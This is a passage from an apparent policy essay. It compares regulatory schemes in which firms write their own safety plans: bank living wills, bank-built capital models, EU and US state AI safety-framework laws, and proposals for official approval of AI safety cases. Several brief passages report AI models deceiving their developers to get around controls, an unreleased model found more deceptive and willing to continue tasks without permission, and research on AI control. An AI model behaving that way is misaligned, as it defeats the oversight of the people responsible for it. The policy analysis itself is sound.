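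Requiring both agencies to agree protects banks from a mistake or a grudge at one of them, but it also makes sanctions less likely. If each agency independently had a 70% chance of rejecting a particular weak plan, both would reject it only about half the time. Their decisions are not really independent, since their staff discuss the same plans, but their disagreements in 2014, 2016 and 2024 show that the second vote often matters.

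### What the failures of 2023 showed

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic Bank followed on May 1. All three were too small to need a living will under section 165(d), because in 2018 Congress had raised the threshold for bank holding companies from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. A separate FDIC rule did cover them, because it requires plans from large insured banks rather than from their parent companies.

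Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic had filed plans under this rule a few months before they failed, according to the Federal Register. The FDIC had not finished reviewing either plan and had sent no comments. Signature's first plan was not due until June. When the FDIC tried to find buyers for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, it lacked important information that planning should have provided.

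These failures are therefore better evidence about the timing of reviews than about the value of a plan that has been reviewed and criticized. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and a review that takes many months is little help when a bank can collapse that fast.

Switzerland provides a better test, and it shows that officials may not risk using a plan in a crisis, even if it is detailed and workable on paper. The Swiss authorities had spent years preparing for the possible failure of Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks. When it ran into trouble in March 2023, they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with public support, because they thought that carrying out the plan might frighten markets more than a sale would.

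None of the eight largest American banks has failed since it began filing living wills, so nobody knows how theirs would perform.

### Shorter plans and milder reviews

The FDIC expanded its rule for insured banks after the 2023 failures and is now cutting it back. Travis Hill, its acting head from January 2025 and now its chairman, said the expanded rule had drawn the "wrong lessons" from the crisis, American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards* reports. In April 2025 the agency waived requirements for material it considered speculative or of little value. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) reports that the FDIC planned to test how quickly a bank could load its records into an online data room for possible buyers.

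On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed a rule that would drop more than half of the required content of resolution plans and move every covered bank to a three-year cycle, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The threshold would rise from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which would release 16 of the 48 banks that must now file. According to National Mortgage News' *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*, Hill describes the change as replacing long road maps written by banks with the information the FDIC most needs to deal with a failed bank. The first submissions would be due no earlier than 270 days after the final rule takes effect, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026). Comments closed on August 31.

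Hill's reasoning starts from the FDIC's usual aim of selling a failed bank over a weekend. Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025) summarizes his view that running a failed bank through a temporary "bridge bank" proved difficult and expensive in 2023. Buyers need accurate data on loans and deposits far more than they need a long narrative about a hypothetical failure. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature support him on this.

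However, a weekend sale depends on finding a large enough buyer, which often makes a giant bank even bigger, as when JPMorgan Chase bought First Republic. A bank that has to explain how someone could break it up may also discover obstacles that bidders would not find in a data room, such as a computer system that every division relies on.

Hill also wants to reward preparation by lowering deposit insurance fees for large banks that show they can give the FDIC quick access to their data and systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026). Withholding the discount from an unprepared bank would work much like a fine, and would not disturb the bank's customers. But a bank could decline the discount if preparing would cost more than it saved.

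The living wills required by section 165(d) have not changed as much, though the reviews have become milder. In May 2026 the agencies reported no deficiencies or shortcomings in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* notes that at least some of the eight had received a shortcoming in every earlier round. The plans may well have improved, since the banks had had more than a decade of practice. But the agencies' leaders had become openly skeptical of the exercise and had fewer staff for it, so a less demanding review could also explain the clean result.

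Jonathan Gould heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, and sits on the FDIC's board. He abstained from the vote to release the letters. He objected that the agencies' guidance had imposed binding requirements on banks without notice or a chance to comment, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). MSHA makes a similar complaint about its own district managers. In June, Gould called resolution planning a "compliance exercise" and said the FDIC should instead spend its resources on rebuilding its ability to carry out a resolution (OCC, 2026).

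Gould's objection stems partly from the vague legal test. The agencies can either explain in detail what "credible" means, which is close to making rules, or leave banks to guess.

### Models that set a bank's own capital

Many large banks also write their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans are. These estimates determine how much capital the banks must have, so the models affect profits more directly than living wills do.

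The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centers, made this possible in its Basel II agreement of 2004. Under the standard method, supervisors assign each type of loan a risk weight, and the bank needs capital worth at least 8 percent of the weighted amount. A loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100 percent, so a loan of €1 million requires at least €80,000 of capital. Under the alternative, the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a risk weight.

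The table applies the Basel II formula to a €1 million corporate loan with a maturity of two and a half years, assuming the bank would lose 45 percent of the loan in a default.

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | €56,000 |
| 1% | 92% | €74,000 |
| 2% | 115% | €92,000 |

If the true chance of default is 1 percent and the bank's estimate is 0.5 percent, the bank can hold about a quarter less capital than it should. Banks gain from low estimates because capital from shareholders is expensive. A supervisor cannot detect the error from one loan, since the borrower will most likely repay whether the chance of default is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. The supervisor needs records of thousands of loans over several years, preferably including a recession.

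Bank-written risk models are closer to plan delegation than living wills are, because a bank needs the supervisor's approval before it uses its model. A bank that loses approval goes back to the standard method and keeps lending, with more capital behind its loans, which is a much milder outcome than a ban on mining. A supervisor should therefore find it relatively easy to revoke approval.

### Evidence from German loans

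*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested whether approved models were accurate. Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007, but supervisors had to approve a bank's models one group of loans at a time, which took years. During that time, the same bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans and on the standard method for others. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, but a low estimate reduced its capital requirement only for the first.

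The three economists used the German central bank's credit register, which records individual loans to large borrowers, to compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults. The estimates were too low for the loans where they determined the bank's capital requirement, but there was no such gap for the others. If the banks had been bad at forecasting, or if the financial crisis had surprised them, both groups of loans should have defaulted more often than predicted. A 2016 version of the paper puts the shortfall at between 0.5 and 1 percentage point, which is large when many companies have only a 1 or 2 percent chance of defaulting in a given year.

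Loans made under the banks' own models had lower risk weights than other loans, but they defaulted more often and the banks lost more on them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the loan officers knew about the risk that was missing from the figures sent to the supervisor. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it.

The study is limited because banks chose which loans to move to the new approach first, and those loans may have differed from the rest in ways the register does not record. It also covers only one country in the first years of a new system, which included a severe recession. But comparing loans within the same bank rules out many other explanations, and the interest rates are hard to reconcile with honest error. Supervisors had approved every model in the study, and its evidence of bias in a drafter's own risk estimates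 is much stronger than the criticisms of safety cases, which rely mostly on individual accidents.

### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Between 2016 and 2021 it carried out a Targeted Review of Internal Models because supervisors and investors doubted that the banks' models produced reliable and comparable results. Its teams conducted 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 findings, including poor data and weak methods for estimating losses.

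The review raised the risk-weighted total for the loans it examined by about 12 percent, or €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8 percent, that means €22 billion of extra capital.

The 12 percent rise suggests that the mistakes mostly favored the banks, since correcting random mistakes would have raised some totals and lowered others, with little overall effect. It does not prove cheating, because supervisors look harder for estimates that are too low and ask banks to add a margin when data are poor.

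The central bank concluded that banks could keep using their models if they corrected the faults. In the meantime, it placed limits on many of the models, such as a higher capital requirement for the bank. It relied on these intermediate sanctions even though revoking approval would not have closed the banks. One reason is that a sudden return to the standard method could have forced some banks to raise a lot of capital at once or lend less.

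The review also shows how much work it takes for a regulator to check an industry-drafted document it has already approved. The review lasted about five years and needed specialists who could rebuild a bank's calculations from its raw data. Few regulators in other industries have such specialists.

### The case for the models, and a floor under them

The standard method has a serious fault of its own, because it encourages banks to take risks. If every unrated company has a risk weight of 100 percent, a bank needs as much capital for a loan to a sound manufacturer as for one to a company close to bankruptcy, and the weaker company pays more interest. A bank also knows its borrowers far better than the Basel Committee does, and it has a reason to collect good data if its model affects how much capital it needs. These are the usual arguments for letting a company draft its own plan.

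Most models may also differ less than the worst cases suggest. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers. It calculated that differences between their models could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 percent to as low as 8 or as high as 12, but for 22 of the 32 the change was within one percentage point. The comparison measured only how much the banks disagreed, so all of them could still have been too optimistic.

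In December 2017 the Basel Committee decided to let banks keep using their own models but limit how much the models can reduce their capital requirements. Under the committee's output floor, a bank's risk-weighted total cannot be lower than 72.5 percent of the total under the standard method. For example, if a bank's total is €100 billion under the standard method and €60 billion under its own models, it must use €72.5 billion. Its minimum capital is then €5.8 billion, compared with €4.8 billion under its own models alone and €8 billion under the standard method.

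The floor works even if the supervisor detects no errors, because it reduces what a bank can save by writing a biased model. Once the bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. Inspections and penalties instead raise the chance and cost of being caught.

Even with the floor, this bank can still gain €2.2 billion, and the floor does not affect a bank whose models are slightly too optimistic but keep its total above 72.5 percent. It also penalizes a bank whose loans are as safe as its models suggest. That bank may sell its safest loans and make riskier ones with the same standard weight. The floor is also only as accurate as the standard method, which supervisors adopted the models to improve on.

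The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in January 2025 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with some temporary exceptions lasting until the end of 2032. The United States already had a stricter floor, in effect 100 percent. Under another section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a large bank's own models cannot reduce its capital below the requirement that applies to banks generally. The models can still show that a bank needs more capital, but the bank no longer gains anything by making its estimates too low.

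## AI laws that make developers write their own safety frameworks

New AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write a safety framework, but no official has to approve it before they train or release a model. German banks, by contrast, needed a supervisor's approval before they could use their own risk models.

In all four places, the developer writes the framework and nobody can reject it in advance. These laws are therefore a form of meta-regulation but fall short of plan delegation, since there is no approval to revoke. The EU comes closest because the European Commission can demand that a developer take a model off the market. The table shows how the laws differ as of early October 2026.

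| Law | Duties begin | What binds the developer | Largest penalty | What officials can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The Act's own duties, which a voluntary code spells out | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The model's access to the EU market |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A duty to follow its own framework | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
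| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | The same, with a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing |

### The European Union

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

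The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The experts published the code on July 10, 2025, and on August 1 the Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged it adequate. AI companies could lobby the experts but, unlike fishers on a take reduction team, could not block a draft by withholding consensus.

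A developer that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security agrees to the following procedure.

1. It writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier and its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.
2. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework.
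3. It assesses each model and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. By the time it releases the model, it sends the AI Office a model report that justifies this judgment.
5. It reassesses the framework at least once a year, and records how and why it has made any change.

The model report resembles a short safety case because the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable. But the developer decides what "acceptable" means, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

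Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but it must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The consequence of not signing is mild, since the company can keep selling its models while it makes its case. Signing mainly offers predictability, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

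The Commission could also have written common rules for the whole industry if the experts had not finished the Code itself by August 2, 2025, or if the AI Office had found their work inadequate. It was not required to do so, whereas American fisheries officials must write a plan when a team fails to produce one. Even so, companies that disliked the draft Code had to consider that the Commission's rules might be worse.

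The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough to determine whether a developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. It may then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

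The 3 percent limit exceeds €15 million for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, which is large enough to affect its decisions.

Once thousands of European businesses have built products on a model, withdrawing it from the market would hurt them as well as the developer. The Commission is therefore more likely to use its intermediate powers, such as fines or a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can also act on its own experts' findings, even if the developer has followed its framework exactly.

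### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, according to the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

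SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models that it runs only internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify any safeguards. It targets "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

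Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The statute gives the Attorney General no express power to stop a release or demand a stricter framework. An official might argue that a framework is not a "compliant document" if it barely addresses one of the ten subjects, but that argument would not apply to a framework that clearly describes weak safeguards.

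Much of the evidence comes from the developer. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without instructions and does $10 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. The developer would probably not have to report this unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

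Employees are a partly independent source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Illinois requires a similar channel with the same updates and reports, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as an advance on California even though SB 53 already required them. The firm notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

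New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must register with the state, but registration does not mean that the state has approved their frameworks. They must also report incidents within 72 hours. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts.

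The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, went further in July 2026. It requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must let the auditor see whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks, how good its internal controls are, and how it could improve its compliance procedures (DLA Piper, 2026).

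The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so the auditor may see evidence that the officials do not. Skipping the audit is a violation. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

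The audit fills a gap, because California and New York don't require anyone independent to check whether a developer is doing what it promised. But it mainly measures the developer against its own promises, as American meat inspections did with meat plants, so a developer with an undemanding framework should pass easily.

The American penalties are also small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If delaying a model by a week to finish its safety tests would cost such a company $50 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it from releasing the model early, even if the fine were guaranteed. The Attorney General might be able to count several violations, and the company could lose customers or staff over a public lawsuit, but the fine alone is a weak intermediate sanction.

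### Private verifiers in California

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the private organizations that audit AI systems. The bills let California withdraw an auditor's status but give auditors no power to withdraw anything from a developer.

The first, SB 813, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. An organization can apply by describing its qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. A designated organization may charge a company a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

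The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also requires the agency to develop procedures for suspending or terminating a verifier's designation. These must consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and other conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence or integrity. The agency has not yet written them, so it is too early to say how easily a verifier could lose its designation or contest the decision.

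No developer has to hire a verifier, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme voluntary. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

McNerney's original bill was much closer to plan delegation. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, based on each body's own plan for reducing risk. These bodies would have certified AI models and decertified those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

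Decertification would have been a fairly credible sanction. The developer would have lost a valuable legal protection but could have kept selling the model, so its customers would have suffered little. But a developer could have looked for the most lenient certifier, and a certifier that withdrew its approval would have risked losing a client. Only the Attorney General's power over the certifiers would have limited these problems.

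Legislators later replaced the certifiers with a state commission that would have written minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on August 24, 2026, removed both the commission and the standards.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed these amendments but still opposed the bill. It objected that California was choosing auditors before deciding what needed auditing, and that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors. It also feared that the lawsuit clause would push companies into buying "voluntary" audits to protect themselves. Some of its members would be paying for these audits, but its point about qualifications is sound, because courts and customers will give weight to a state designation even if the verifier's methods are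 poor.

The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits the AI controls needed to comply with California law must first join a state register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or taking on a client in which they have an interest that would impair their judgment. Their reports must disclose any important gaps in the evidence they could obtain, which should make it harder for a developer to present a limited inspection as a clean result.

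The agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking these rules, after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bans an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

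### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit (2026) notes that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Officials can publicly criticize a company they think has broken the accord, but they cannot fine it. As of October 7, Congress had not passed a law to back up the accord.

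A binding federal law could affect the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois officials must identify federal rules on incident reports, risk reduction and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, so that developers can comply with those instead. A voluntary accord would probably not qualify, since it imposes no requirements. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the two California bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

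### When a developer weakens its own framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development of a model if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge but introduced regular risk reports. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace.

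An official who objected would first have to work out which document was legally binding. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A developer can thus keep ambitious promises separate from legally enforceable ones. If the pledge to pause appeared only in the voluntary policy, dropping it did not change the framework that California enforces.

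Suppose a developer pledges in its legally binding framework to pause training if a model crosses a certain threshold. On March 1, the developer's tests show that a new model has crossed it. On March 2, the developer deletes the pledge, and on March 3, it continues training.

In California, the developer has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, so it could wait until April 1. The Attorney General could sue if the developer missed that date or if the justification was materially misleading. SB 53 does not specify whether the old pledge binds the developer until the new version is public, and a court might hold that it does. If the pledge does not bind the developer during that period, the developer has probably complied with SB 53 throughout. It would have broken the law if it had continued training before changing the framework.

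New York's Attorney General would have similar powers from 2027 and could seek a larger penalty for repeated violations. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would also check whether the developer had kept to its framework, and might discover that it had changed the pledge only after seeing the test results. But the auditor would measure later conduct against the weaker version, and nobody could order the developer to restore the pledge. California's voluntary verifiers could criticize the change only if the developer had hired them to review it. Under the White House accord, a government official could only complain.

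The European Commission could do more. A signatory to the Code would have to record the change and its reasons, and the Commission could ask for the test results. If the Commission's own evaluation of the model raised a serious concern, it could request new safeguards or keep the model off the market, regardless of what the revised framework allowed. These powers did not yet apply when Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. To use them, the Commission also needs enough skilled staff to notice the problem and prove it.

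If changes needed prior approval, the old pledge would stay in force until an official accepted the new one. A British offshore operator likewise needs the reviewers' acceptance for any material change to its safety case. The official might well have accepted Anthropic's reasons. But a regulator that approved every developer's framework could also have addressed them by holding competitors to the same pledge. A company cannot do that on its own, and a law that requires only publication does not enable it to.

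### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned OpenAI. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

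The dispute shows that outsiders can use a published framework to hold a developer to account. Vague wording also helps the developer, because an enforcer has to prove that the critics' reading of the framework is correct. A regulator that had to approve the framework could have insisted on a clearer sentence beforehand.

By early October 2026, no state or EU authority appeared to have announced a penalty under these laws. That is weak evidence of how willing officials are to act, since SB 53 had been in effect for only nine months and the European Commission's enforcement powers for only two. The Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters (2026).

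### Whether publication is enough

Supporters of transparency laws argue that officials do not yet know what a good framework looks like. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature wrote of building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", and published frameworks and incident reports could supply that evidence. If officials had to approve frameworks now, they might lock in methods that turn out to be wrong or reject good ones they did not understand. The California Governor's Office (2025) also points out that the law provides for annual recommendations on updating it, although under the text of SB 53 these address only the definitions of which models and companies the law covers.

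This is a strong argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against approval. Coglianese and Lazer gave vague criteria as one reason for early approval, and the workload would be modest because only a few companies train models above California's thresholds. Hiring people who could judge the frameworks would be harder for an AI regulator, since the companies it oversees want to hire them too.

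Requiring approval could also delay improvements. A developer that discovers a new danger should be able to add a safeguard without waiting months for permission. A law could let developers strengthen their frameworks without approval and require it only for changes that weaken them. That distinction can be difficult to apply because one revision may do both. Anthropic's rewrite, for example, removed one commitment and added others.

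The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to decide whether to buy. Publishing safety frameworks lets customers, journalists and rival researchers compare developers, and a developer may keep its promises to avoid embarrassment. But an investor who ignores a warning mostly loses their own money. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, most victims will never have used the model or read its developer's framework, and will have had no chance to refuse the risk.

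The duty to follow one's own framework also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from it, because an Attorney General can more easily prove that the developer broke a precise promise. An official who must approve the framework can object to vague promises. The EU partly solves this problem even without approval, because a developer that promises very little must still meet the AI Act's own duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

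## How a regulator could review and revoke approval of an AI safety case

No AI law passed so far gives an official the power to approve a developer's safety plan. If a regulator had that power, the obvious thing to review would be a safety case for each system. OpenAI began using safety cases in 2026, and its own executives decide whether to veto a training run after reading one.

### What developers and researchers have written so far

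According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case usually informs a decision in three stages. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. Their 2024 sketch of a safety case went through none of these stages because it described an imaginary model. Under the sketch, the developer doesn't need a new case for improvements of up to a year of expected gains from better prompts and software tools, plus further training using up to roughly a tenth of the original computation.

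Anthropic also published safety case sketches in 2024. It said they were not full safety cases, which it thought could easily run to hundreds of pages.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research subject in the same year. Its researchers have since written sketches and templates for particular arguments, as Feakins and colleagues describe. One is for arguing that a model is not capable of serious cyberattacks. Another covers "AI control", meaning precautions that should hold even if the model tries to get around them. These documents could not stop anything, because they were patterns for others to follow and no developer's plans depended on them.

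Feakins and colleagues found a fault in the cyber template. Its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack is based directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two. A regulator would need that argument because a model's failure at, say, fifty hacking exercises is evidence for the claim only if the exercises resemble the attacks people fear and the testers drew out the model's full abilities.

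Developers have also published risk reports on real models. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed that the risk was very low. The models were already in use, so the review came too late to delay their release.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches and then quit. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes an essay he published on October 3, 2026, saying that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, so he probably would not expect a new kind of document to solve the problem by itself.

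Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but cannot block a launch itself. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

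卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the steps.

1. The training team writes the case. It explains how the team will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
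4. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
6. If the company discovers something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, it immediately starts a plan to pause every run affected.

The duty to pause when a safety case no longer holds means that OpenAI in effect revokes its own approval. The dissent report is also a good way to counter confirmation bias, because it makes one person responsible for arguing that the run is unsafe. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company could lose its lead during a long pause.

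The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, and would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Counting blocked attempts would help a regulator, because they are likely to be much more common than successful ones and so give earlier warning.

The guidelines at first covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November 18, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before it went to customers, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

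In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too willing to continue a task without permission. thezvi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to scrap a poor product, so the cancellation is weak evidence of how OpenAI's reviewers would treat a dangerous model that customers wanted. The pauses in training are better evidence because OpenAI says they put it at a competitive disadvantage.

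Outside review was less advanced. In an October 9 statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was still finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors.

### Proposals for official approval

Many proposals are based on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether an American company may sell a new medicine after reviewing the company's trials, and can later withdraw its approval. Unlike a pill's ingredients, an AI model can change after approval, because its developer can train it further or give it new tools. A model can also do damage before it is sold. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 report by Cole Salvador, therefore proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment.

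*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an assessor score each intended use of a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (whether the system does what people intend), effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. The system would have to reach a threshold on every score, and for safety-critical uses the low end of each margin of error would have to reach it too. If the threshold were 70, a system that scored 90 on four subjects and 74 on control, with a margin of error of 6, would fail for a safety-critical use because its true control score could be 68.

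A system that passed would get a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, or if the model's behavior drifted or the rules changed. Hospitals and insurers could check at any time whether a certificate was still valid, so users would learn of a revocation quickly.

Saparning's paper is one engineer's proposal, and its scoring rule needs revision. The rule defines risk as expected harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily unless assessors reversed the scale. A bigger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to turn test results into a reliable score for alignment.

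The most prominent proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his main proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government authority to block models judged unsafe;
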